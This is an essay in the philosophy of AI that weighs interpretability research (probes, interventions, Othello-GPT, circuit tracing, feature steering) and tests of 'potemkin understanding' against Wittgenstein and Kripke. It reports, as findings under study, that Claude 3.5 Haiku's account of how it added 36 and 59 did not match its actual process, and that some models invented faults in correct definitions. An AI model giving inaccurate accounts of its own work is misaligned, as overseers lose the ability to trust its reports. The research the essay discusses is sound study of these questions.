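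This also explains why Sita's later answer is usually right, since the remark and the answer both come from the same thought. A model that answered "the animal" all fifty times would have the disposition but, in their view, no such thought. They could add that its answer can't connect "bat" with anything, because "the animal" is only another output and needs an intention as much as "bat" did.

Wittgenstein could reply that people's explanations also consist of signs, and that explanations end when someone acts on them. If the chatbot were part of an agent that went on to book a wildlife surveyor for the pavilion rather than an auctioneer, its answer would be connected to an action as well as to other sentences. He would also want to know how anyone finds out about an implicit intention, as he did with unconscious toothache. We find out which concept was behind Sita's remark by asking her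 and seeing what she does, and a model could pass both tests. To exclude the model, Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to rely on what is inside it. They describe implicit beliefs as involving internal units that correspond to things and vary systematically with them. Facts about tokens and training can't rule out that a model has one such unit for flying bats and another for cricket bats, so someone would have to examine the model's internals to find out.

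## Whether a model's internal states carry meaning: evidence from 2022 to 2026

Researchers can record every number a language model computes while writing the word "bat", and they can change any of those numbers to see what it writes instead. Nobody can do this with a human brain. But the numbers have no labels, so before researchers can report that a model has one internal state for the animal and another for the cricket bat, they must decide what would count as having such a state.

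Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and turns them into experiments. On her proposal, a pattern of activations represents a property of the text, such as whether a noun is plural, if it meets these criteria:

- *Information*: the pattern carries information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses this information to perform its task.
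- *Misrepresentation*: the pattern could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

She refers to a pattern across many inputs because nobody can learn anything from a single activation without a way to decode it.

Millière and Buckner, whose conditions are similar, use a state's function to explain how it can be wrong. Suppose flies usually cause a certain state in a frog's brain, and bees occasionally do. If the state is about whatever causes it, it means "fly or bee" and is never wrong. We can say the frog mistook the bee for a fly only if the state is *supposed* to detect flies. Natural selection can give the frog's state that function, and Millière and Buckner think training can do the same for a network's states.

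### The keys to the cabinet

In their example, a model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet". It should give "are" a higher probability than "is", although the nearest noun is singular. The hypothesis is that some internal state represents the subject as plural.

A researcher begins with a *probe*, a simple classifier that learns to tell singular from plural subjects using only the activations at one layer. If it also succeeds on sentences it wasn't trained on, the activations carry information about number. Harding makes this precise with a quantity from information theory. Let *Z* be the number of the subject and *h* the activations. The information that *h* carries about *Z* is the uncertainty about *Z* beforehand, minus the uncertainty that remains when one knows *h*:

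$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h).$$

The probe's average loss *L*, which measures how badly it predicts, can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known, so the activations carry at least $H(Z) - L$ bits of information. If half the subjects are plural, the initial uncertainty $H(Z)$ is one bit, so a probe with a loss of 0.1 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.9 bits about grammatical number. A probe that fails shows much less, because a better one might succeed.

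A state that meets only this condition carries information just as clouds carry information about rain. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) connects probing with a long tradition that explains representation in terms of information, such as the information smoke carries about fire. In the philosopher Fred Dretske's version, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so, which means the state can't be mistaken. Harding's measure is an average over many sentences, so it allows exceptions, but it gives no reason to count them as mistakes.

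A model may also contain information that doesn't affect its output. To test whether a model uses information about grammatical number, researchers remove that information and leave everything else unchanged. Suppose that, after "the man with the children", the model originally gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the intervention brings both to about 50%, the model was relying on the information. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the intervention has changed something, but the model still treats the subject as singular. Millière and Buckner report that Lasri and colleagues (2022) erased information about number from a model's activations and found that its subject-verb agreement got worse.

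A model's errors allow a further test. Suppose the model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are", and the probe classifies its state as plural. The researcher shifts the state until the probe classifies it as singular. If the model now writes "is", the original state probably misrepresented the subject as plural and so caused the wrong verb. If the probe had classified the state as singular from the start, the error more likely arose in later processing. In a similar example from Harding, a model rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it has misclassified "waltzes" as a verb.

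The last test, for misrepresentation, is less clearly a condition for content. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain a system's successes and failures. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes her explanations less general. If the same state helps a model choose "are" and later "they", it is natural to say that it represents the same thing both times. David Chalmers thinks that an adequate theory of content must allow for error, but that the possibility of error doesn't determine what any state is about. Millière and Buckner follow him. The researcher who "corrects" the state already knows that "key" is singular and that the verb ought to agree with it, so the test relies on a standard of correctness and can't be its source.

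One could apply the same procedure to the cricket pavilion example, using a probe to try to identify from the activations at "bat" whether the text is about the animal or the equipment. If shifting the state from the animal to the equipment changed the next sentence from "It may be asleep" to "It may be valuable", the model would have something rather like the two concepts that Hattiangadi and Schoubye attribute to Sita, and one of them would help explain the model's words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still deny that the state was a thought, but they would need a reason other than the facts about tokens and training.

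### What a later layer does with a state

A later layer uses information about number only in the sense that different information would lead to a different output, as different holes in a pianola's roll would lead to different notes. Intervention is a good way to discover such dependence, but the word "use" in Harding's criterion is not enough to connect these experiments with Wittgenstein's suggestion that the life of a sign is its use.

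Use in Wittgenstein's sense also involves people correcting one another, as when a customer sends the grocer back for a missing apple. Nothing similar happens between a model's layers, because training scores only the predicted words and nobody checks whether a layer uses its input correctly.

The verb "are" is correct after "the keys" because English speakers say "the keys are". An engineer who knew every weight in the model but no English couldn't tell which of its verbs were mistakes. The standard for judging the plural state therefore depends on use in Wittgenstein's sense, even though the state itself has only the pianola's kind of use.

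### A board made of moves

Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues described in 2023, gave early evidence that predicting text can produce internal states that correspond to what the text describes, as well as to properties of the text itself, such as grammatical number. In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on 64 squares, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs turns them over. The researchers trained the model on lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C4", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. After training on about 20 million computer-generated games, the move it ranked most likely was illegal only about once in 10,000 predictions.

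Small neural networks used as probes could read from the activations of Othello-GPT, a model trained on sequences of Othello moves, whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. Simpler, linear probes did badly at this task. Neel Nanda and colleagues then trained linear probes to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and these did very well. The earlier linear probes had done badly because they were trained to classify discs by colour. A researcher chooses the categories a probe is trained on, so a probe's failure may reflect that choice and not the model.

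Li and colleagues also changed the model's internal state for a single square, as if someone had turned over a disc, and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. In positions that could arise in a game, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. This is strong evidence that the model's moves depended on the state of the squares and not just on which moves often follow others.

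Millière and Buckner cite studies from 2024 that complicate this result. The studies suggest that the model has no single, consistent procedure for working out the board. It seems to combine many local rules, some of which conflict. One rule was roughly that B4 is empty if it doesn't occur before A4 in the list of moves.

The states may still have content even if the model relies on shortcuts. A person who judges that a shop is shut because the lights are off is using a shortcut, but his judgement is still about the shop. The shortcuts do matter for the claim that the model represents the *game*, because a collection of local rules may fail where a general rule wouldn't. The case also provides little evidence about whether a model's states can be about physical things. A program generated the training games as random sequences of legal moves, so there was no physical board for the states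 to be about, only positions that the rules define.

### True statements and their negations

An internal state that represented whether a sentence was true might reveal when a model was writing something false. Several groups have trained probes to find such a state, using lists of true and false statements. Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested these probes in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. According to Millière and Buckner, probes that had learned to separate true statements from false ones did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements.

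To do worse than chance, a probe has to be systematically wrong. For example, it could have learned to detect whether the terms in a sentence belong together. It would then correctly label "Paris is in France" true and "Paris is in Japan" false, but it would also incorrectly label "Paris is not in France" true and "Paris is not in Japan" false.

Another method, which uses no labels, looks for a feature of the activations that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, as the probabilities of truth should. Levinstein and Herrmann object that truth isn't the only property that behaves like this. For example, if most people believe a statement, few believe its negation, so the method might find a feature that tracks popular opinion instead.

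The failures count against those probes but don't show that models lack such a state. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Lennart Bürger and colleagues found that part of the difference between a model's internal states for true and false statements reverses when the statements are negated, while another part stays the same. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences mixes the two parts, but training it on negated sentences as well can let it separate them.

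Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, require more than Harding does before calling a state belief-like. The state should be accurate, guide what the model writes, and be coherent, so that the model doesn't accept both a statement and its negation. The same decoding method should also work across subjects such as cities, chemistry and company directors. They think Harding's misrepresentation criterion is redundant for this purpose. Millière and Buckner report that Herrmann and Levinstein concluded that current methods didn't meet these standards.

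### 36 + 59

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which describes how they traced the way Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at various short answers, including its answer to 36 + 59. They built a more readable substitute for part of the model out of *features*, patterns that each tend to become active for a recognisable kind of input. They then drew diagrams of which features contributed to which, and checked parts of these diagrams by intervening on the model.

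The model added the numbers through two pathways rather than by the method children learn at school. One pathway estimated the size of the answer. The other found its last digit, using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. If the estimate puts the answer between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. The last-digit feature was also active in texts that contained no explicit sum, for instance where the model had to predict the publication year of a numbered journal volume.

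When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. Nothing in the diagram corresponds to carrying. The researchers suggested that the model had learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn its own method of getting the answers.

The explanation may not be simply false, because the reason for an action differs from its cause, a distinction Wittgenstein draws in the *Blue Book*. He imagines showing a man a sample of red and later telling him to paint a red patch. The man may do it automatically, but if someone asks him why he chose that colour, he can still point to the sample and show that his patch matches it. This gives a reason, which Wittgenstein calls a justification *post hoc*, by showing a way that leads to the result under accepted rules. A statement of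 the cause is a hypothesis, which needs the support of repeated observations.

The diagram is a hypothesis about what caused the model's answer. Carrying the 1 is a good reason for answering 95, and people often give reasons of this kind. Someone who has known since childhood that seven eights are 56 may explain the answer by adding seven to 49, the product of seven sevens. But the researchers had asked how the model *got* the answer, and it replied in the past tense. Its reply correctly justified 95 but wrongly described how the model had reached it.

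The *Blue Book* also distinguishes a process that *accords* with a rule from one that *involves* it. A pupil who is told to square 1, 2, 3 and 4 writes 1, 4, 9, 16. This accords with squaring, but equally with

$$n^2 + (n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4),$$

which gives the same four numbers and then 49 instead of 25. If the pupil writes down the rule of squaring in algebra and works from it, that rule is involved in a way that no other is. Wittgenstein requires an expression of the rule to form part of the calculation, as when a chess player looks up each piece in a table before moving it.

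By this test, the rule for carrying wasn't involved in producing 95, though the answer accords with it. The last-digit feature is harder to judge. It works rather like one line of a table, and researchers call such features lookup tables, but the words "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" are the researchers' label. Asking whether the feature expresses a rule or merely causes a 5 is another way of asking whether it has content, so the rule can't be used to settle that question. Wittgenstein avoided this difficulty by imagining the whole calculation on paper, where anyone can see which signs the pupil is using.

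Kripke's sceptic would ask whether the model means plus or quus. His original example fails here, since 59 isn't less than 57 and quus would give 5 for 36 and 59 rather than 95. But he can move the exception to numbers larger than any the model has met. Engineers can answer this better than Jones could, because they can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and search the network for a component that would switch to a different answer above some limit. If their diagram of the network were complete and contained no such component, the model wouldn't be following a rule with that exception.

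However, the mechanism would probably fail to add two forty-digit numbers unless the model could write out the steps, and a complete diagram of it would explain the wrong answer as well as it explains 95. As with people who forget to carry, we could say that the model adds and gets long sums wrong, or that it computes some other function and gets them right. Both descriptions are consistent with every weight in the network. Kripke had made the same point about calculating machines. Their gears may slip, but what counts as slipping depends on what the machine was meant to do.

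So knowing the mechanism rules out particular functions, but it doesn't make any answer incorrect. The standard of correctness has to come from somewhere else, perhaps from what training selected for or what people want when they ask for a sum. The diagrams are also far from complete. The Anthropic researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes it as normal for several mechanisms to work in parallel to produce one output.

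### A bridge and a history of selection

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews the evidence that the feature is about the bridge. It became active for descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", in several languages, and for pictures. That might also be true of a feature for bridges in general, so the researchers checked that its strongest activations occurred only when this bridge was present. They then forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model had previously said that it had none. It now replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge and described its beautiful orange colour.

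Beckmann and Queloz note that this misapplies the term "Golden Gate Bridge", and that a genuine concept must allow for correct and incorrect applications. But the researchers forced the error. Pressing on someone's eyeball until he sees two lamps shows that the eye contributes to his seeing, but you need to know what eyes are for to say that it is working badly. Likewise, the experiment shows what the feature does, but you need a theory of its function to say what it is supposed to do.

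*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) examines whether a language model's vectors could be about things without anyone interpreting them. It starts from an older puzzle by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad about a learner who has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, much like Durt's example of the Chinese book. A language model seems to be in the same position, with vectors in place of characters.

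Training a model only to predict words may not be enough to make its internal states about things outside language. Such training preserves states that help to predict words, so it can plausibly give a state the function of tracking plural subjects. It less plausibly gives one the function of tracking a bridge, since only the words about the bridge affect training. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that post-training changes this. People who judge a model's responses prefer factually accurate ones, among other things, and training then strengthens the states that contribute to accurate answers. These states acquire the function of carrying information about the world, much as a frog's detector acquired the function of tracking flies. If they are right, a model doesn't need a camera or a body for its states to be about things outside language, and adding a camera wouldn't be enough to make them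 so.

One objection is that judges can reward only what *seems* accurate to them. If they all believed that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, training would favour that answer. The function of the relevant states may therefore be to track what judges believe, which is close to the popular opinion that Levinstein and Herrmann thought a probe might have found instead of truth.

A defender of Millikan's theory can reply that judges' beliefs about bridges and capital cities are mostly true, and that their truth helps explain why certain states repeatedly lead to approval. This is plausible where judges look things up, but weaker where they share a mistake or can't check the answer. Training on mathematics and programming problems relies less on opinion, because a program either passes its tests or doesn't, but these problems concern a small part of the world. The theory therefore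 gives a clearer result for some states than for others, and nobody has yet shown that post-training selected the bridge feature in particular for accuracy.

### The man who watches his own brain

In the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein imagined an intervention experiment in which a man looks at a group of objects while a physical probe enters his brain. Whenever the tip of the probe reaches a certain place, a small part of his visual field disappears. After enough trials, one could match places in the brain with places in the visual field, and the man might answer the question "Where do you see the book?" with "three inches behind my left eye". Wittgenstein says that this answer has no sense until someone explains it, and that the experiment would give it one.

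Wittgenstein also imagines a man who watches his own brain in a mirror while he thinks. He says the man is observing a correlation between two phenomena, not one thought from the inside and the outside. One phenomenon is a train of images and sensations, or the experience of speaking or writing a sentence. The other is the sight of his brain at work. Wittgenstein thinks either could reasonably be called an expression of the thought, and that it is confused to ask which of them is the thought itself.

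A successful probe also establishes a correlation, but it connects the model's state with a fact about the text rather than with an independently identified thought. In the experiment with the keys, the label "plural" came from people who had read the sentence. The man, by contrast, knows what he is thinking without looking in the mirror, so he can correlate his thoughts with what he sees there. The model's own reports could stand in for the man's experience, but its explanation of 36 + 59 shows that a report can differ greatly from the process it describes.

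Researchers can still say that a model represents the subject as plural at a certain layer. This means that the model's state at that layer varies with the subject's number and that the verb depends on that state. The probe and the intervention make this claim clear and could show it to be false. The same experiments don't yet make clear what it would add to say that the model is *thinking* that the keys are plural.

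In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers observes that finding a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge doesn't reveal what a system makes of the bridge, such as whether it believes the bridge is closed or wants it to be open. He proposes that researchers look for these *propositional attitudes*, and challenges them to develop "thought logging", which would list a system's attitudes as it worked. To avoid a dispute about whether machines have beliefs exactly like ours, he speaks of *generalised* attitudes, which share the role of belief or desire without all its human features. Thought logging would need a theory of which internal states amount to which attitudes, and philosophers haven't agreed on one, as their disagreements over misrepresentation and function show.

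The strongest opposition to this way of talking comes from Peter Hacker. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), he and the neuroscientist Max Bennett argued that scientists commit a *mereological fallacy* when they say that a brain believes, interprets or decides. The fallacy is to ascribe to a part what makes sense only of the whole. A clock tells the time, but none of its cogwheels does. In the same way, people need brains to understand sentences, but their brains don't understand anything. The argument relies on Wittgenstein's view that the criteria for applying such words lie in what a living creature says and does, and a brain can't look puzzled, ask for an explanation or fetch the wrong flower when asked for one.

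Bennett and Hacker were writing about brains, but their objection applies at least as well to the claim that the twelfth layer of a network knows a sentence's subject is plural. It has less force against Harding, who says she is concerned only with representation by components, not with the sense in which a person represents something. She also explains what she means by "representation", as Wittgenstein asked of anyone who wanted to speak of unconscious toothache. Coelho Mollo and Millière are equally careful, and say they make no claim about whether models understand language or anything else. Chalmers assigns attitudes to the whole system rather than to its parts, although Hacker would presumably say that the whole system isn't enough like a living creature to have them either.

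Daniel Dennett gave a different answer to Bennett and Hacker. He thought it was often useful to ascribe a much-reduced kind of belief to parts of a brain, provided the parts are simpler than the person whose abilities they explain. This seems reasonable as long as nobody draws conclusions from the reduced sense that follow only from the full one. People searching for a lie detector could easily make this mistake. Suppose a reliable probe shows that a model has an internal state marking a sentence as false while writing it. The state could meet all of Harding's criteria for having content, but so could the same state in a model writing a villain's lines in a play. To call the sentence a lie, we would also need to know whom the model was answering and what they had asked for.

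## Saying that a model understands: one question or several, 2022 to 2026

When people say that a chatbot understood them, they usually mean that it gave them what they asked for without a second explanation. Few of them have any view about how it works internally. Philosophers disagree about how seriously to take such remarks, and much of the disagreement is about whether understanding is a single ability. If it is, a model that explains a rule well can presumably follow it too, but if "understand" covers several abilities and a model can have one without the others, researchers have to test each of them.

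In "Talking About Large Language Models", first circulated in December 2022, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan urged caution about saying that models know or understand things. Suppose someone types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and a model adds "Neil Armstrong". In Shanahan's view, the person has really asked which words are likely to come next, given how words are distributed in a huge body of human text, rather than who first walked on the Moon. He doesn't mind engineers saying, as shorthand, that a model "knows" something. But people learnt to use "know", "believe" and "understand" about one another, in a world they share and can check their words against. Someone who applies these words to a model may start to expect everything else that goes with them in people.

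The argument about the Moon comes close to the redescription fallacy. By the same reasoning, a quizmaster is really asking how the contestant's larynx will move. The worry about expectations is more serious and doesn't depend on that argument. Shanahan also distinguishes a bare model from a larger system that perceives and acts, and thinks psychological words suit the larger system better.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take the opposite view in "Going Whole Hog" (2025). They first argue that everyday remarks, such as "the chatbot answered my question" or "it made a suggestion", are literally true. They then reason that answering a question takes knowledge, that whoever knows something believes it, and that whoever acts has intentions. By steps like these, they conclude that systems such as ChatGPT have understanding, beliefs, desires and intentions. They deliberately leave consciousness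 out.

But people also say that the speaking clock told them the time, and nobody concludes that the clock believes it is noon. Cappelen and Dever can reply that a chatbot, unlike the clock, can handle further questions. This is a good reply, but it means that the support for the conclusion depends on how many other things the chatbot can do, not on the word "answered" by itself.

In mid-2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, Julian Michael and colleagues asked 480 language-processing researchers whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in "some non-trivial sense". They were almost evenly divided, with 51% agreeing. For models that also learn from images or other data, 67% agreed, but only 36% thought that tests using text alone could measure such understanding. Respondents could interpret "some non-trivial sense" differently, so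 those who gave opposite answers may not have actually disagreed.

Surveys of the public have asked more about consciousness. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) found that two-thirds of 300 Americans thought ChatGPT might be conscious to some degree. In 2025, with the philosopher Jonathan Birch, they asked 410 people to rate a model's mental capacities, then let them revise their answers to a task after seeing the model's advice. People who rated its intelligence highly took more of the advice, while those who credited it with a greater capacity for experience took, if anything, less. Their use of the advice is probably better evidence of how they regard the model than their survey answers, and it suggests that they rely on a model because it seems competent, whatever they think about its inner life.

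### What a doctor wants to know

Queloz and Beckmann argue that we can't decide whether to trust a model without asking whether it understands. In their example, a doctor consults a model about a puzzling patient, and it proposes an unusual diagnosis. She could look at the model's score on a medical benchmark, but two models that both score 95% may handle rare cases very differently. She could also look at its record on similar patients, but which patients count as similar depends on what disease this patient has, which is what she consulted the model to find out.

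So she has to ask about the process behind the answer, for example whether the answer depends on the causes of the disease or only on words that often occur together, whether it would stay the same if the wording changed, and whether it fits what the model says about treatment. Philosophers define understanding by features like these. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that someone who talks only of pattern-matching, but then separates trustworthy patterns from the rest, has brought back the concept of understanding under another name.

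They illustrate the difference with an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that added 36 and 59. The prompt described a woman, thirty weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. The described symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, and these activated the features for visual disturbances, so the model did not go straight from the words of the prompt to its answer. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's first suggestion became decreased appetite, which would point to its second hypothesis, a disorder of the bile ducts.

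The doctor would like to know this kind of thing, but she may not need the word "understand" for it. She trusts the patient's blood pressure monitor without asking whether it understands what it measures. Queloz and Beckmann could answer that a monitor does one job, which its makers can test completely, while nobody can list in advance the cases a diagnostician will meet. That seems a fair reason to want a concept that covers more than past results. Shanahan's worry about the word remains, though, because a colleague who hears that the model understands preeclampsia may also expect it to realise that the patient is frightened.

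### From features to a jury

In their earlier paper, Beckmann and Queloz divided understanding into three tiers. They assumed that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. A model has *conceptual* understanding when a single internal feature connects many appearances of one thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does. *State-of-the-world* understanding connects such features into facts, for example that Michael Jordan plays basketball, and keeps track of changes. Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board is a natural example. *Principled* understanding replaces a store of separate facts with a compact procedure that covers them all.

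The best-known example of the third tier began with an accident. A researcher was training a small network to add numbers that start again after reaching a limit, like the hours on a clock. It seemed only to have memorised its examples, but he left it running while he went on holiday, and when he came back it could also do sums it had never seen. Neel Nanda and colleagues later worked out how such a network does this. It treats each number as an angle and adds the angles on several circles that turn at different speeds. In effect, it gives each possible answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* a score of

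$$\sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{p}\right),$$

where *p* is the size of the clock and each *k* is the speed of one circle.

On an ordinary clock, eight hours after six o'clock is two o'clock. A circle with *k* = 1 gives two o'clock a score of 1, only slightly more than the 0.87 it gives three o'clock. A circle with *k* = 3 gives three o'clock a score of 0, but it gives six o'clock the same score as two o'clock. If the network adds the scores from both circles, two o'clock gets 2, three o'clock gets 0.87 and six o'clock gets 0.5, so the right answer is clearly ahead.

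Larger models use circles too. Queloz and Beckmann describe a 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues, who found that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month eight months after June, the model computes 8 + 6 = 14 in base ten and only later converts 14 to February. It therefore uses one procedure for questions that look quite different.

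The tiers rank the ways a network can be organised internally, not what people expect of someone who understands. The small network reaches the highest tier for addition, yet it can't explain addition, say what adding is for or notice a wrong total on a bill. Anyone who says it understands addition is using "understands" in a very limited sense.

By September 2026, Queloz and Beckmann had become more doubtful about the ordinary concept of understanding. They think it assumes that a person's understanding of a subject is located in one place, from which all the related abilities come. They compare a language model to a jury whose members are replaced every morning. Each new panel reads the notes that earlier panels left on a table and adds its own, some expert and some silly. The jury eventually reaches a single verdict, although no juror ever grasped the whole case. The panels are the model's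 layers, and the notes are the features active in it. Queloz and Beckmann call this condition *polyphony*.

They report several findings that support the comparison. Researchers searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small part of the network that could do a certain task alone, and found several with little overlap. Other researchers found a mechanism that correctly judged whether an argument was valid, but the model sometimes rejected valid arguments with absurd premises, such as "All apples are vegetations", because other mechanisms outweighed this one. A model trained on taxi routes in Manhattan sometimes made impossible turns, and its makers concluded that it had no proper map of the city. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later recovered an accurate map from its activations and traced the mistakes to the step that places the taxi on the map.

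A mistake therefore doesn't show that a model lacks any sound internal process. Success can also mislead. A version of GPT-2 that classified film reviews as favourable or unfavourable did well partly because it had learnt which actors appeared in well-reviewed films, and changing an actor's name often reversed its classification.

Queloz and Beckmann propose that a model understands what it is doing in a given case if its output comes from "sound circuitry". The circuitry must reflect the structure of the subject closely enough for the task, the case must activate it in the right way, and it must control what the model says. It may combine several crude methods, as Claude's did for 36 + 59. Queloz and Beckmann also propose two measures of understanding. Its *depth* depends on how accurate and general the circuitry is, and its *hold* depends on how reliably the circuitry governs the output.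 The taxi model's understanding would have considerable depth but a weak hold.

The new definition revises the concept of understanding, whereas Wittgenstein wanted only to describe it. In the *Investigations* he says that philosophy leaves the use of language as it is, and that reforming our terms for particular practical purposes is possible but isn't his business. He would have no reason to forbid the new definition, but he would probably reject the claim that the old concept assumes a single seat of understanding. His examples of the pupil and the number series show people applying "understand" without that assumption. On his view, the single seat is part of how philosophers picture understanding.

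The ordinary use of "understands" does include an inference that goes wrong with models, from explaining something well to doing it well. Wittgenstein remarks that pricing cheese by weight would be pointless if lumps of cheese often grew or shrank for no obvious reason. The practice depends on cheese being fairly stable, although nobody mentions this when buying it. Similarly, teachers can accept an explanation as a sign of understanding because in people the ability to explain usually comes with other abilities. If it doesn't in models, the same explanation from a model is weaker evidence of understanding, whether or not people have a seat of understanding.

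Applied to a pocket calculator, the new definition would also imply that the calculator understands addition, because it has sound circuitry for addition, every sum activates that circuitry, and the circuitry controls what appears on the display. Queloz and Beckmann offer their definition only for AI models, and could say that a calculator's understanding would have a tiny scope. Searle would say that it has none, and most people would agree. The definition may still be a good guide to which answers to trust, but it would then identify which mechanisms are trustworthy rather than which ones understand.

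### Defining a rhyme and finding one

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether models that can explain a concept can also apply it. They begin by asking why exams work. A student who correctly answers twenty questions about game theory has left thousands unanswered, yet we conclude that she understands the subject. They argue that this is reasonable because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake.

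They put this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that says of every relevant string, such as a definition or an example, whether it is valid. Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation and $\mathcal{F}_h$ the set of interpretations that people actually have. A set of questions *S* is a *keystone* if it is a smallest set for which

$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f = f^*.$$

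A model has *potemkin understanding* if it gets everything in *S* right and still has the wrong interpretation. The name comes from the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

The definition is a practical answer to Kripke's sceptic. A test of only small sums can't distinguish plus from quus, but teachers needn't worry, because no pupil ever turns out to mean quus. With a model, nobody knows in advance which strange interpretations are possible.

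Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. For the concepts they had defined correctly, the models then had to judge whether something was an example, write an example on request, and alter a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. About 28% of their judgments were wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and they failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the alterations. On the writing tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed least often (23%) and Qwen2-VL most often (62%).

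In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it then had to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it said they don't.

Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to produce examples and, in a separate conversation, to judge them. GPT-4o's judgments contradicted its examples about a third of the time, compared with fewer than 2% of cases for the reasoning model o3-mini. In another test, models wrote new questions on a topic, answered them and graded the answers. Claude correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked that answer wrong. On this test, the reasoning models did no better than some of the others, which is hard to explain if both tests measure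 the same confusion.

A critical post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition doesn't establish understanding even in people. It also objects that the study has no human comparison. Both points are fair. Mancoridis and colleagues say that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make the mistakes they show, but they didn't test this. The post's complaint about the published failure rates is weaker. It halves them all because the study doubled rates to make guessing count as 1, but the study doubled only the rate for judging examples, so the 40% failure rates for writing and altering examples shouldn't be halved.

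To address the worry about definitions, Mancoridis and colleagues tried larger keystones, which added correct judgements about examples to the definition. This improved the results only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model also answered ten further questions correctly. That standard is strict, since someone who is right 95% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, would get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

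The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with models from 2026. The closest work, *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, 2026), tests a related ability. The researchers took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or swapping some words. They expected models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 to recognise the genuine definitions but miss the subtle changes. Instead, the models were better at rejecting false definitions than at accepting true ones, and most of them looked for faults or even invented them. Opus 4.6 tended to accept definitions, often even after noticing a problem.

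Some of these rejections may be reasonable. The standard defines a hyperparameter as a variable used to define the structure of a neural network and how it is trained. Engineers also use the term for methods without neural networks, so an expert might well call the official definition too narrow. The test shows that the models' judgments differ from the standard's definitions, which matters to anyone who has to follow the standard, but it is weaker evidence that the models don't understand the terms.

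Queloz and Beckmann don't think "potemkin" is the right description of GPT-4o's failure with the poem. Nothing stood behind Potemkin's painted fronts, but GPT-4o could explain the rhyme scheme and recognise the mistake, so there was something behind its explanation, even if that didn't control its writing. The study's results can't show whether a mechanism was missing or other mechanisms outweighed it. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* reports the opposite case, citing research presented in Vienna in 2024 which found that a model's ability to generate content doesn't depend on understanding it.

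A model may also fail a test for a reason other than lacking the ability being tested. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". A model that understands beliefs should answer that she expects chocolate. When the experimenter made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still often gave that answer, although she could see the popcorn. Later researchers found that many such mistakes disappeared when the prompt stated that people can see into a transparent bag. The model had apparently been missing a fact about bags rather than the idea that people have beliefs.

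### Patients who know the rule

Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would combine right and wrong answers as GPT-4o did, but neurologists have met people who do something similar. In the 1960s, the neuropsychologist Brenda Milner had patients sort cards by colour, shape or number and work out from the examiner's responses when the rule had changed. Patients who had lost part of the frontal lobes often kept to the old rule. Some did so although they could say what the test required, or even that they were putting the card in the wrong place.

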